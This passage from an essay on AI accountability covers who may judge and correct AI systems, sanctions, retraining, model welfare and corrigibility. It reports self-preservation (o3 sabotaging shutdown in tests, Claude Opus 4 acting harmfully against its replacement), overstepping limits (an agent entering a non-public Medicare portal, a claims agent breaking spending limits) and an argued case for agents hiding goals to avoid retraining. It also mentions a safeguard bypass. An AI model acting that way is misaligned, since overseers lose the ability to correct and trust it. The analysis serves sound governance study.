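The forum passes judgement and decides on any sanction. The insurer or the developer would pay a fine, while a loss of permissions would fall on the agent, though the insurer would have to impose it. In the update, the operator rewrites the instructions or the developer retrains the model, so the system usually doesn't make the change itself. It takes an active part mostly in the response and the debate.

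In Kun's example of accountability done well, the system also takes no part in those steps. In 2020 a team of researchers examined how Pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened job applicants, applied the four-fifths rule. Under this American guideline, no group's hiring rate should fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's. If half of the men got through, for instance, at least 40 per cent of the women had to. Nobody asked the algorithm to explain itself, which would have been pointless. Pymetrics employees explained the code, and the auditors reached their verdict without debating it with the company. The company had 30 days to fix any problems before publication, and it passed.

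### Authority, questions and limits

*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) sets three conditions for accountability. The actor and the forum it answers to must recognise each other's authority, the forum must be able to question the actor, and its scrutiny must limit the actor's power. If authority is not recognised, the actor gives an account only by choice. An actor that nobody outside can question answers only to itself, which the paper does not count as accountability.

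They then describe any accountability relation by seven features: its context, range, agent, forum, standard, process and implications. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on a loan. The context is lending, the range is the algorithm that assesses creditworthiness, the agent is the bank and the forum is the customer. If the data were discriminatory, the customer can request an explanation (the process) and perhaps get the decision revised (the implication).

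The agent in this example is the bank, not the algorithm, and the other agents they list are also people and organisations, such as designers, managers and development firms. This is a big change for Floridi, who with Sanders had called programs accountable because they could be sources of good or evil. Novelli and colleagues even describe the agent as accepting praise or blame, although they add that someone can be accountable without being morally responsible, as under strict liability. Anyone who wants to hold the claims agent itself to account can use their framework, but has to put a machine in a role they gave only to people and organisations.

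Novelli and colleagues also distinguish four goals of accountability: compliance with standards, reporting, oversight and enforcement. Different forums tend to pursue different goals, which can cause what they call the problem of "many eyes". A regulator might fault the claims agent for hasty refusals while a manager faults it for being slow.

### What each forum can see and do

At least seven forums might examine the twelve closures.

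| Forum | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| User, such as a claims handler working with the agent | The agent's answers in particular cases | Question it, override it, report a problem |
| Operator (the insurer) | Claims files, logs and instructions, but not the model's training | Change its instructions and permissions, or stop using it |
| Developer | Training, internal tests and perhaps the model's inner workings, but not necessarily the claims files | Retrain the model or withdraw it from all customers |
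| Auditor | Whatever a contract or a law opens to it | Publish findings or refuse a certificate |
| Regulator | Whatever it can compel, often from many insurers | Order changes, impose fines, suspend the service |
| Court | Evidence that the parties bring or must disclose | Decide the dispute, award compensation, forbid a practice |
| Affected claimants | Their own letters and policies | Complain, appeal, sue or go to the press |

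None of them can see everything. A claimant knows about one closure and may think it was bad luck, while the insurer can see that there were twelve. The developer could discover that the same model ignores spending limits at other companies, which the insurer would never learn from its own files.

Even the operator may see very little of how a system works. Kun describes how the school district in Houston, Texas, used a company's software to rate teachers by their pupils' test results. The district used the ratings to decide on dismissals and pay rises, though neither it nor the teachers could find out how the software produced them. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district adopted the software. A court can be a powerful forum, but many teachers must have lived with the ratings for years before it helped them.

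Some writers would leave much of the judging to customers, who can stop buying a bad product. Kun compares this to a king telling his barons to leave England if they think he plunders too much. Relying on customers would work particularly badly in insurance, where most of them learn how a company treats claims only after they have suffered a loss.

### What makes a forum legitimate

A hacker who took over the insurer's computers could question the claims agent, judge it and switch it off, but would have no right to do so. The hacker lacks legitimacy, which seems to depend on five conditions. The same conditions apply to forums that judge people.

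The forum needs *authority under known rules*, so that people can tell its judgements from arbitrary decisions. The insurer and its customers should be able to find out in advance who may judge the agent, by what standard, and with what possible consequences.

It also needs *competence*, which for the twelve closures means understanding both insurance and how language models fail. But competence alone is not enough. A brilliant engineer at a rival insurer has no right to retrain the claims agent. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to think that knowing better gives someone the right to rule.

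A forum needs *independence* from the party it judges because, if it has a stake in the verdict, it may reach the convenient one without noticing its bias. *A hearing for those affected* improves the evidence, since a customer may know that the surveyor photographed the wrong wall. It also shows her that the forum considered her interests. Others must be able to *review* the forum's decisions, because even a competent and independent forum makes mistakes.

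Few forums fully meet all five conditions, and small matters do not require it. The supervisor isn't independent of the insurer, but she can legitimately correct the agent's spelling. She has a weaker claim to the last word on whether the insurer owes a family the cost of a new kitchen. (How a model should respond to a forum that lacks legitimacy is a question about corrigibility.)

### The developer as judge

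The developer is the party most competent to call a model to account, since it knows the model best and is often the only one that can retrain it. But it also writes the standard, decides whether the model has breached it, and profits from the model. OpenAI, for instance, wrote its Model Spec, tested its models against it and used one of those models to grade the results. A developer could therefore be too lenient towards a model that sells well. It could also be too harsh, and attribute a failure to the model's behaviour when hurried testing was the cause.

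Employers, like AI developers, write the rules, judge those who work under them and profit from the work, and few people think this makes all workplace discipline illegitimate. But a dismissed employee can go to a tribunal, and an injured customer can go to court. A developer can likewise be a legitimate first forum for an AI system's everyday faults, provided that someone outside the company can reopen the case.

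It may be harder to have someone other than the developer write the standard. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) argues that alignment work has the most leverage in the documents that encode a model's values, but warns that American laws regulating their contents would run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An outside auditor could avoid this problem by checking models against whatever standard their developer had published. This would not fix a bad standard, but the developer would no longer judge its own compliance.

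Auditors have conflicts of interest too. Frida Polli, the founder of pymetrics, co-wrote the paper that reported the company's audit. Kun cites a warning about "audit-washing", in which powerful companies use audits to look accountable without being so. He suggests copying a laboratory at the University of New Hampshire where networking companies pay to have their equipment tested. Because many companies pay, the laboratory presumably depends less on any one of them. But they pay for testing because nobody will buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that fails to connect to other devices. Kun thinks neither the market nor the law yet puts comparable pressure on AI developers.

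### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

A government depends less on a developer's profits, but a dispute in June 2026 showed that its authority can also be in doubt. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

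According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was an "is-informed" letter, which told the company it now needed an export licence. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. Their method made the model identify software weaknesses and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one.

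The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser. Sacks said that the method could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that the letter gave no details and that other public models could find the same weaknesses.

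Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

The government questioned Anthropic, not Fable, about what people could make the model do. We can therefore learn little from the case about whether a model can be accountable, but it does test the legitimacy of a forum that can withdraw a model.

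The order did poorly by the standard that rules should be known. Rozenshtein finds its legal basis plausible but calls it "a standardless export letter". He doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because American export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of software. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and that it was unclear why it had singled out Anthropic. When the models returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026). This is much vaguer than a requirement to block a known method.

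There were also doubts about independence, because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic and the Pentagon's head publicly celebrated the order. Competence was less of a problem, because the Commerce Department has its own centre for testing AI. But according to Anthropic, the centre's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones justified an emergency order.

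The best defence of the order is that a government facing a possible cyberattack cannot hold a full hearing first. Medical regulators also sometimes suspend a doctor before hearing the whole case. Even the Center for American Progress' very critical *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System...* allows that the action may have been legitimate. But urgency justifies only a delay in giving reasons and holding a hearing, and the secrecy continued. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, found in October that the government had still not published its framework for later models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

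The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the government restrict models temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. An outright ban on such powers would protect developers from arbitrary orders but leave them with the final say over their own models.

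### The Medicare breach

Australia's government had a much clearer right to ask questions when an OpenAI agent got into one of its own systems in June 2026, but it did not know about the incident. The agent had been researching the cost of public healthcare and reached parts of a Medicare statistics portal that, according to the government, were not public. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later (Novaknown, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

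Kun's process starts with a request, and nobody can request an explanation of something they have not noticed. Requiring the agent to report its errors would not necessarily have helped, because it would normally report to the company running it. The people affected would then depend on that company to tell them, and it may have reasons to wait.

The delay also made the facts harder to establish. OpenAI said its model had seen aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both sides said there was no evidence that anyone's personal records had been accessed. OpenAI presumably held the record of the agent's steps and the government held the records of its own server, so neither could check the full account alone. After 84 days, questioning the agent would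 help little unless OpenAI had also preserved the model and its inputs.

A forum that receives the facts still has to act on them. Companies caused some delay, but Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages revealed delays in Canberra too.

After several incidents with AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that voluntary reports from companies had not been enough. Arnold called for mandatory reporting, with the power to investigate serious incidents. That power matters because a company could comply with a reporting rule by sending a short, flattering summary. In the insurance case, a regulator would want the insurer to report the twelve closures within days, while customers could still appeal, and would want to inspect the logs.

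### When the judge understands less than the judged

Even a legitimate forum with all the records might not understand them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that accountability has always relied on a rough equality of understanding between those who hold power and those who judge them, an assumption that didn't need stating because both sides were human.

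Rost gives a central bank as an example of a manageable gap. Its economists know more than most legislators, but the bank publishes minutes, its leaders testify, and politicians can replace them. These checks are fairly independent, so if the minutes are uninformative, a hearing may still expose a bad decision. He thinks the checks would fail together with a vastly more capable AI system, because the forum could not follow the record or tell a good justification from a bad one, and the system might evade any sanction.

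Suppose each of three checks misses one serious error in ten. If the checks fail independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. If they all fail in the same cases, because the forum doesn't understand those cases, one in ten gets past them.

Rost distinguishes this from mere opacity. Judges in Wisconsin have used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Its developer treats its workings as a trade secret, but people could understand them if the company disclosed them. Research into the inner workings of AI models may reduce more technical kinds of opacity. Neither disclosure nor research would help if a system's reasoning involved steps that no human mind could follow.

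His main case is a superintelligent system with a formal role in government, which is very different from a program that handles burst pipes. But he expects checks to start failing together wherever the gap in ability grows faster than the tools for understanding AI improve.

One reply is that a forum can judge a system by its results without following its reasoning, as patients judge a surgeon by how many of her patients recover. Rost answers that a far more capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it, and that it would be hard to know what would have happened without it. The insurer could manage the second problem for the claims agent by giving a random 5 per cent of claims to human handlers and comparing the outcomes, but no such comparison is possible for a single decision that affects a whole country.

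Other AI systems could also do some of the checking, and Rost thinks any workable arrangement for a superintelligent authority would probably need several systems that check each other. This would help if they made different mistakes. If they had learned from much the same data, they might miss the same errors, and the forum would have to decide which of them to trust without being able to follow the reasoning of any of them.

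Some standards take much less understanding to apply than others. Anyone can see that spending 7,200 breaks a limit of 5,000, so a forum could hold even an agent far more capable than itself to a spending limit. It would be much harder to judge whether the agent had taken proper care or respected the purpose of the limit. If people gave very capable systems only simple rules that a forum can check, an agent could keep every rule and still treat customers badly in ways that no human judge would notice.

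## Correction, modification and withdrawal: how they work and what limits them

After the review of the twelve closures, the insurer has to decide what to do about the claims agent. With a human employee, the seriousness of the offence would help it decide, because most people think worse offences deserve harsher responses. If the agent deserves nothing, the insurer has to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each response instead.

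### From new instructions to deletion

Correction, modification and withdrawal cover at least five different measures. Suspension is a temporary withdrawal, and deletion is a withdrawal that nobody can reverse.

| Measure | What changes | Speed | Can people undo it? | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions or permissions | What the agent reads, or what the software lets it do | Minutes to hours | Yes | More claims wait for a human |
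| Suspension | Whether the agent runs | Minutes | Yes | Work stops or goes to staff |
| Retraining | The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds | Days to months | Only if somebody kept the old weights | Other behaviour may change too |
| Withdrawal | Whether anybody can use the system | At once, or after a notice period | Yes, while a copy survives | Users must move to another system |
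| Deletion | Whether the system exists | Minutes, if there are few copies | No | Nobody can use or study it again |

Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions helps only if the agent follows it, whereas software that rejects any closure above 5,000 euros works even if the agent misreads the rule.

OpenAI used two of the quicker measures in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, too flattering. The company first changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. Over about a day, it then restored the previous version, which it could do because it still had that version.

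The effects of retraining are harder to predict. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares it to scolding a puppy that urinates indoors. The puppy may learn not to urinate in the living room but still do so in the bedroom. A model retrained on the twelve closures might stop closing large claims and start leaving them unanswered. Engineers therefore have to test for much more than the original fault. The insurer may also depend on the developer to do the retraining, and changing a model that many companies use can disrupt work that was going well elsewhere.

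Anthropic's *Model deprecations* illustrates an orderly withdrawal, although the company retires models to make room for new ones and not because of any fault. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. On 5 June 2026, for example, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, which gave customers two months to test a replacement. A forum that withdraws a dangerous model cannot wait that long, and customers lost Fable 5 within days of its release. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot fully withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

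Deletion is the last of Floridi and Sanders's steps of censure, but it is rarely needed to stop a system from doing harm, because taking the system out of use and storing it securely is usually enough. Deletion can make sense for other reasons. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had developed from users' photos, because of how the company had used the photos rather than anything the models had done. In the insurance case, deletion would destroy evidence, because investigators could no longer test the agent on the same claims.

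### Corrective action in the EU AI Act

European law already provides for most of these measures. Article 20 of the EU AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system violates the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it.

The EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" in a narrower sense than the one used so far. Under Article 3, it means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market, while "recall" means getting back, disabling or taking out of service a system that its users already have. If a software company had sold the claims agent to several insurers, withdrawal would prevent further sales, but only a recall would stop the agent from handling claims.

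Article 20 does not apply yet. The EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, delays it until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in one annex, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in certain regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. Article 20 may never cover the claims agent, because the annex lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims for burst pipes.

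Since 2 August 2026, national authorities have had their own powers under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act. An authority that suspects a system of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's requirements, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority can itself restrict or withdraw the system. These powers have limited reach for now because the main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until 2027. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the rules on prohibited practices and transparency among those that authorities can already enforce.

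The European Commission also supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but says it prefers to start with technical discussions.

None of these provisions places a duty on an AI system. Under Article 79, the authority has to pass on the company's arguments when it notifies other countries of a restriction, but nobody has to ask the system anything. The Act therefore provides for severe consequences without treating the system as an actor. One practical advantage is that the authority need not decide whether a thousand copies of a system are one agent or many, because Article 79 makes the company fix every system concerned that it has supplied in the Union.

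### Which thing to correct

Anyone who wants to hold the agent itself to account will find that decision harder to avoid. A customer who says "the agent" closed her claim could mean at least four things. The first is the conversation or session in which a program read her file, which may have lasted three minutes. The second is the deployed agent, which combines a model with the insurer's instructions, tools, permissions and stored notes. The third is the model's weights, which the developer may also supply to hospitals and banks. The fourth is the product line, which keeps its name when new weights replace the old ones.

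Ending the session would achieve nothing, because the next one would start from the same instructions and weights. Engineers can't retrain a product line, though it can lose its reputation. The thing to correct is usually either the deployed agent or the weights, and the insurer can run an experiment to help decide which. Suppose its agent wrongly closes 12 out of 100 large test claims. If a different model with the same instructions closes 11, the instructions are probably at fault and the insurer should rewrite them. If the other model closes none, the first model's weights become the more likely cause. The developer then needs to know, because agents at other companies may have the same weakness.

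This method finds the part that needs repair. Arbel and colleagues have a more ambitious aim, which is to give the law a way to tell one AI agent from another. They imagine a household whose AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models and many cheap helper programs. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The helpers no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the program that approved the connection.

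For Arbel and colleagues, *thin* identification means tracing an AI system's actions to a human who may have to answer for them. *Thick* identification means dividing AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can give each agent a reason to behave. They think the law needs both, because people cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. They note that an employer's liability would do little to restrain an employee who was planning a murder for private reasons.

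In their view, thick identification has to follow goals, because a penalty deters only those who mind it. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and the law can deter them only by treating them as one agent.

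Arbel and colleagues infer from shutdown tests that at least some AI models extend a kind of self-concern to their copies. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. The model resisted less when the instruction was to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often after reading that no other copy of them existed. But the models may have reacted only to more dramatic wording, so these results are weak ground for deciding which programs a court should treat as one.

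Arbel and colleagues propose a company that humans own and AI systems run, which would spare courts from having to count AI systems. This "algorithmic corporation", or *A-corp*, could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, which would link every official act to the company and its registered owners. The AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with programs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents that take precautions to avoid paying damages.

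This kind of selection depends on some A-corps failing, however, and those that fail could be unable to pay the people they have harmed. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime. The A-corp proposal also assumes that AI managers have lasting goals that money can advance, but the claims agent may have no aim beyond finishing the claim in front of it. The insurer can repair that agent without knowing whose goals it shares, because copies with the same weights and instructions are likely to have the same fault anyway.

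### Ships, slaves and copies

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, also want courts to be able to sanction AI systems, but they decline to ask what an AI system really is. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies grant to solve practical problems. Because a society can grant some of these without the others, it could make an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

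The case that worries them most is a program without an owner. It earns enough to pay for its servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms somebody. They compare it to a ship. Ships can do great damage while their owners hide behind companies in distant countries, so admiralty courts let claimants sue the ship itself. If no owner comes forward to pay, the court can seize the ship or its cargo and sell it. A court could similarly seize the program's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

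The comparison with ship arrest shows that courts can sanction a thing without believing that it has a mind. But sanctioning a ship doesn't hold it to account, because the court doesn't ask the ship to explain the collision. Arrest also works partly because the owner wants the ship back and partly because there is only one of it. A program without an owner has nobody to pay for its release, and a copy may already be running elsewhere.

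For AI systems that do have owners, Leibo and colleagues borrow an idea from Roman law. A Roman could give his slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the fund's value limited the owner's liability. Under their proposed "digital peculium", an AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause. Suppose the twelve customers lost 7,000 euros each, or 84,000 in all. A fund of 50,000 would at least guarantee them some money. But if it capped the insurer's liability, as the Roman fund capped the owner's, they would be 34,000 euros short, so a minimum fund without a cap would serve them better.

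Roman slaves often saved up their peculium to buy their freedom, so they had a stake in the fund too. The claims agent's fund would just be the insurer's money in a separate account. It could compensate customers, but the agent would have no obvious reason to mind losing it.

An AI agent could undermine all such schemes by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company close it and open a "phoenix" company in its place. People find it harder to escape a sanction because they cannot easily change their bodies or their social ties. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to make escape harder for agents. The first gives each agent a permanent registered identity, perhaps with money at stake, and the companies that supply large models refuse to serve agents on a register of offenders. The second makes an agent's right to operate depend on its relationships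 with a supervisor and an organisation, which would have to vouch for it and could both face milder sanctions if it did harm.

Both methods rely on the suppliers of large models to act as gatekeepers, so they might not stop an agent running on openly published weights. In the insurance case, the claims agent is unlikely to flee, but the insurer could withdraw it and relaunch the same model with the same instructions under a new name. An order covering every system with the faulty part would be harder to evade than one naming a particular agent.

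### Deterrence and retraining

According to Leibo and colleagues, a sanction can deter, satisfy people's desire for retribution, remove a faulty system from use or reform it. Unlike deterrence, removal and reform can work on an agent that has nothing to lose.

Deterrence depends on what the agent expects. Let *G* be what it gains from an act, *p* the chance that somebody catches it, and *L* the loss that would follow. If the agent simply weighs expected gains and losses, the threat deters it when

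*pL* > *G*

Suppose an A-corp saves 50 euros each time it closes a large claim without referring it, and auditors catch one such closure in 20. A fine of 2,000 euros makes the expected loss 100 euros per closure, which is more than the A-corp saves. But if the A-corp can move its money to a copy before the court acts, leaving only 500 euros to collect, the expected loss falls to 25 euros and the A-corp can expect to profit from each closure.

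Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, so the law should grant them some property rights to deter them. A serious drawback is that people would have to make AI systems richer and more independent before being able to threaten them with anything.

Engineers can retrain a model to change what it tends to do, whether or not it owns anything, cares what happens to it or expects the change. They can retrain it once and replace every copy they control with the new version, including copies that have never wrongly closed a claim.

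Arbel and colleagues mention both processes when they argue that AI agents respond to incentives. Rewards in training change the model's weights, while liability changes only the costs of the agent's actions. To persuade sceptics, they built a simulation in which readers can watch language models change their behaviour as the legal consequences change. The models could be avoiding a loss or inferring what the user wants. The insurer could test this by telling its agent that the fine for a wrong closure will fall on an unrelated company. If the agent becomes just as careful, the threat worked as an instruction, and a clearer instruction would have cost less.

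A fund that shrank with each admitted error could also discourage the agent from reporting its mistakes, as penalties in training can. The insurer would do better to correct the agent and reserve threats for people and companies, who already have money and reputations to protect.

### Treatment that need never stop

Retraining aims to improve an agent, not to punish it. C. S. Lewis thought that such treatment could be worse than punishment, even if it sounds humane. In "The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment" (1949), he attacked the view that the state should only cure offenders or deter others, and never punish people because they deserve it. He argued that desert is the only link between punishment and justice. If a thief's sentence is meant as a cure, we can ask only whether it works, not whether he deserves ten years in prison. Experts decide when it has worked, and they hold the offender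 until then. Lewis wrote that people who torment us for our own good "will torment us without end" because their consciences approve.

Herbert Morris developed a similar argument in "Persons and Punishment" (1968) by comparing two systems. In one, people who break the rules are punished in proportion to what they did, after which nothing more can be demanded of them. In the other, wrongdoing is a symptom and the response is therapy. Therapy need not be proportionate, since a minor symptom can indicate a condition that takes years to treat. Doctors also need not wait for an offence if they can detect the condition earlier. Morris concluded that people have a right to punishment, because punishing someone respects their choice to break the rule, whereas therapy treats that choice as something that happened to them.

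Retraining closely resembles Morris's therapy, since the developer could retrain the agent a hundred times in response to twelve closures, or before it had closed anything, because of a worrying test result. Nobody thinks an engineer wrongs a spam filter by adjusting it before it makes a mistake. Morris was defending persons who have a right to respect for their choices, and a system without that right loses nothing when people ignore its choices. Lewis complained that compulsory cures put adults on a level with infants and domestic animals, which suggests he saw less wrong in treating infants and animals that way.

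Even so, people other than the agent have reasons to want a limit on correction. Each retraining may disrupt the work of those who rely on the model. A company could also use "correction" as a pretext, for instance by retraining a claims agent because it approved more valid claims than the company wanted. Lewis's suspicion of experts applies especially to AI developers, because the same company may diagnose the fault, treat it and decide when the treatment has worked.

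### Necessity and least harm

People who reject desert can reply to Lewis that treatment has a limit if nobody may impose more of it than the danger requires. Pereboom and Caruso's comparison with quarantine depends on this idea, since a carrier should go free once she can no longer infect anyone. European courts apply a similar test, proportionality, when governments restrict people's rights. The restriction must be able to achieve a legitimate aim, there must be no milder measure available that would work as well, and the burden must not outweigh the benefit.

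By this test, retraining the claims agent would be excessive if the twelve closures resulted only from missing currency information, but it may be necessary if the agent generally puts speed ahead of its instructions. The insurer can suspend the agent in the meantime. Permanent withdrawal is justified only if retraining fails or would take too long. Deletion will nearly always be excessive, because secure storage prevents the same harm.

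Weighing the burden against the benefit can also rule out a measure even when no milder one would work. Suppose that one wrong closure a year still gets through, and only another round of retraining would prevent it. The retraining would also make the agent refer 3,000 simple claims to humans, and each of those customers would wait three weeks longer. That would probably be too great a burden for preventing one wrong closure a year.

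Limiting measures to what is necessary can still allow severe ones. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without being ill. The authorities confined her from 1907 to 1910 and released her on condition that she gave up cooking. In 1915 they found her working in the kitchen of a maternity hospital where typhoid had broken out, and they kept her in quarantine until she died in 1938. A prison sentence for what she had done would probably have been much shorter. Containment remains necessary for as long as the danger lasts, so an AI system that nobody knows how to repair may never return to service.

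If the developer alone judges what is necessary, Lewis's worry about experts remains. A forum can reduce it by requiring the developer to identify the danger, explain why a milder measure would fail, and submit to an outside review by a fixed date. Under Article 79, for example, the Commission and other member states normally have three months to object when a national authority itself restricts a system.

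### If correction can hurt

If an AI system were a moral patient, correction would burden the system as well as people. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue that there is a moderately strong tension. To keep AI systems safe, developers may confine them, watch them, deceive them in tests, alter their values or shut them down. Doing these things to a human or an animal would raise serious ethical questions.

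If AI systems can suffer harm, the case against harming them is stronger because they cannot deserve blame. Many people think that a criminal's guilt makes his suffering in prison easier to justify. That justification would never apply to a system that cannot be guilty. Dogs are in a similar position. An English court can order the destruction of a dangerous dog, but it can also let the dog live on condition that the owner keeps it under proper control, for example with a muzzle. The court cannot use guilt to justify killing the dog, so it has to consider whether the dog would still be a danger.

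It is hard to know which measures would harm an AI system. Most people would rather change their opinions than die, but retraining might harm a model more than storage would, because retraining could remove something it cared about, while a model in storage may lose nothing it could miss. The answer also depends on what entity has the interests. If it is the deployed agent, including its instructions and stored notes, saving only the weights would not preserve it.

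Anthropic has nevertheless started by promising, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models when it retires them and records their preferences, though it does not promise to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed mostly neutral views about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published guidance for such users.

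Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to the model. In its interview the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company has not committed to doing the same for later models.

Welfare is the most speculative reason Anthropic gives for these steps. Another reason is safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue against its replacement by ethical means, but it took harmful actions when the test left it no other option. Models might resist withdrawal less if it were less final, so a gentler policy might also be safer. Arbel and colleagues point out that the promise can reduce resistance only if what Anthropic preserves shares the goals of the agent it shuts down.

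The interviews are weak evidence of what is good for a model. Anthropic acknowledges that the answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company. It also thinks aversion to shutdown can be partly addressed by training, which can lead models to see their replacement more positively. A model trained this way will probably say it is content to be retired whether or not retirement is good for it. Morris's therapy raises the same difficulty, because a therapist who can reshape a patient's wishes can always obtain the patient's consent.

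The rule of least harm is still useful when nobody knows whether a system has interests. Anthropic describes storing weights as a low-cost step, so it is a reasonable precaution even if the chance that it matters is small. Keeping every old model in service is much harder to justify, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. If two measures would protect the insurer's customers equally well, the forum should choose the one less likely to harm the agent, which might mean removing a permission rather than changing the agent's values. If only retraining would protect them, the agent's possible interests would be a reason to retrain it carefully, but would hardly justify letting it keep closing claims.

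## Corrigibility as accountability to a legitimate forum

Every measure open to the insurer, from new instructions to deletion, works only if the claims agent does not obstruct it. This agent probably has neither the means nor any reason to obstruct, but a more capable one might have both. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown. An agent that answers to a forum seems to need this disposition, because the forum's judgement achieves little if the agent can evade the consequences.

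Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". They expect at least four things of such a system:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
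4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it changes itself or builds other systems.

### Why an agent might avoid being changed

An agent that pursues a goal will judge any proposed change by its current goal. Suppose the claims agent's only goal is to close as many claims as possible, and the insurer plans to retrain it to care about closing them correctly. The retrained agent would close fewer claims, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the retraining. It would have this reason even if it feared nothing and placed no value on its own existence. A father would likewise refuse a pill that made him stop caring about his children, even if he knew he would be happy afterwards.

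It doesn't help if the agent understands what its designers wanted. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that discovers its programmers meant to give it a different goal still has its original goal, and now has a reason to hide it. This is a serious problem because developers are unlikely to get an agent's goals exactly right on the first attempt. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even in the most optimistic case, developers will have to improve the goals step by step, and that a smart AI system would not, by default, let them.

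Developers could penalise deception, but an agent that still had a reason to deceive them would look for methods the penalty did not cover. Soares and colleagues compare such a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They would prefer an agent that had no reason to resist.

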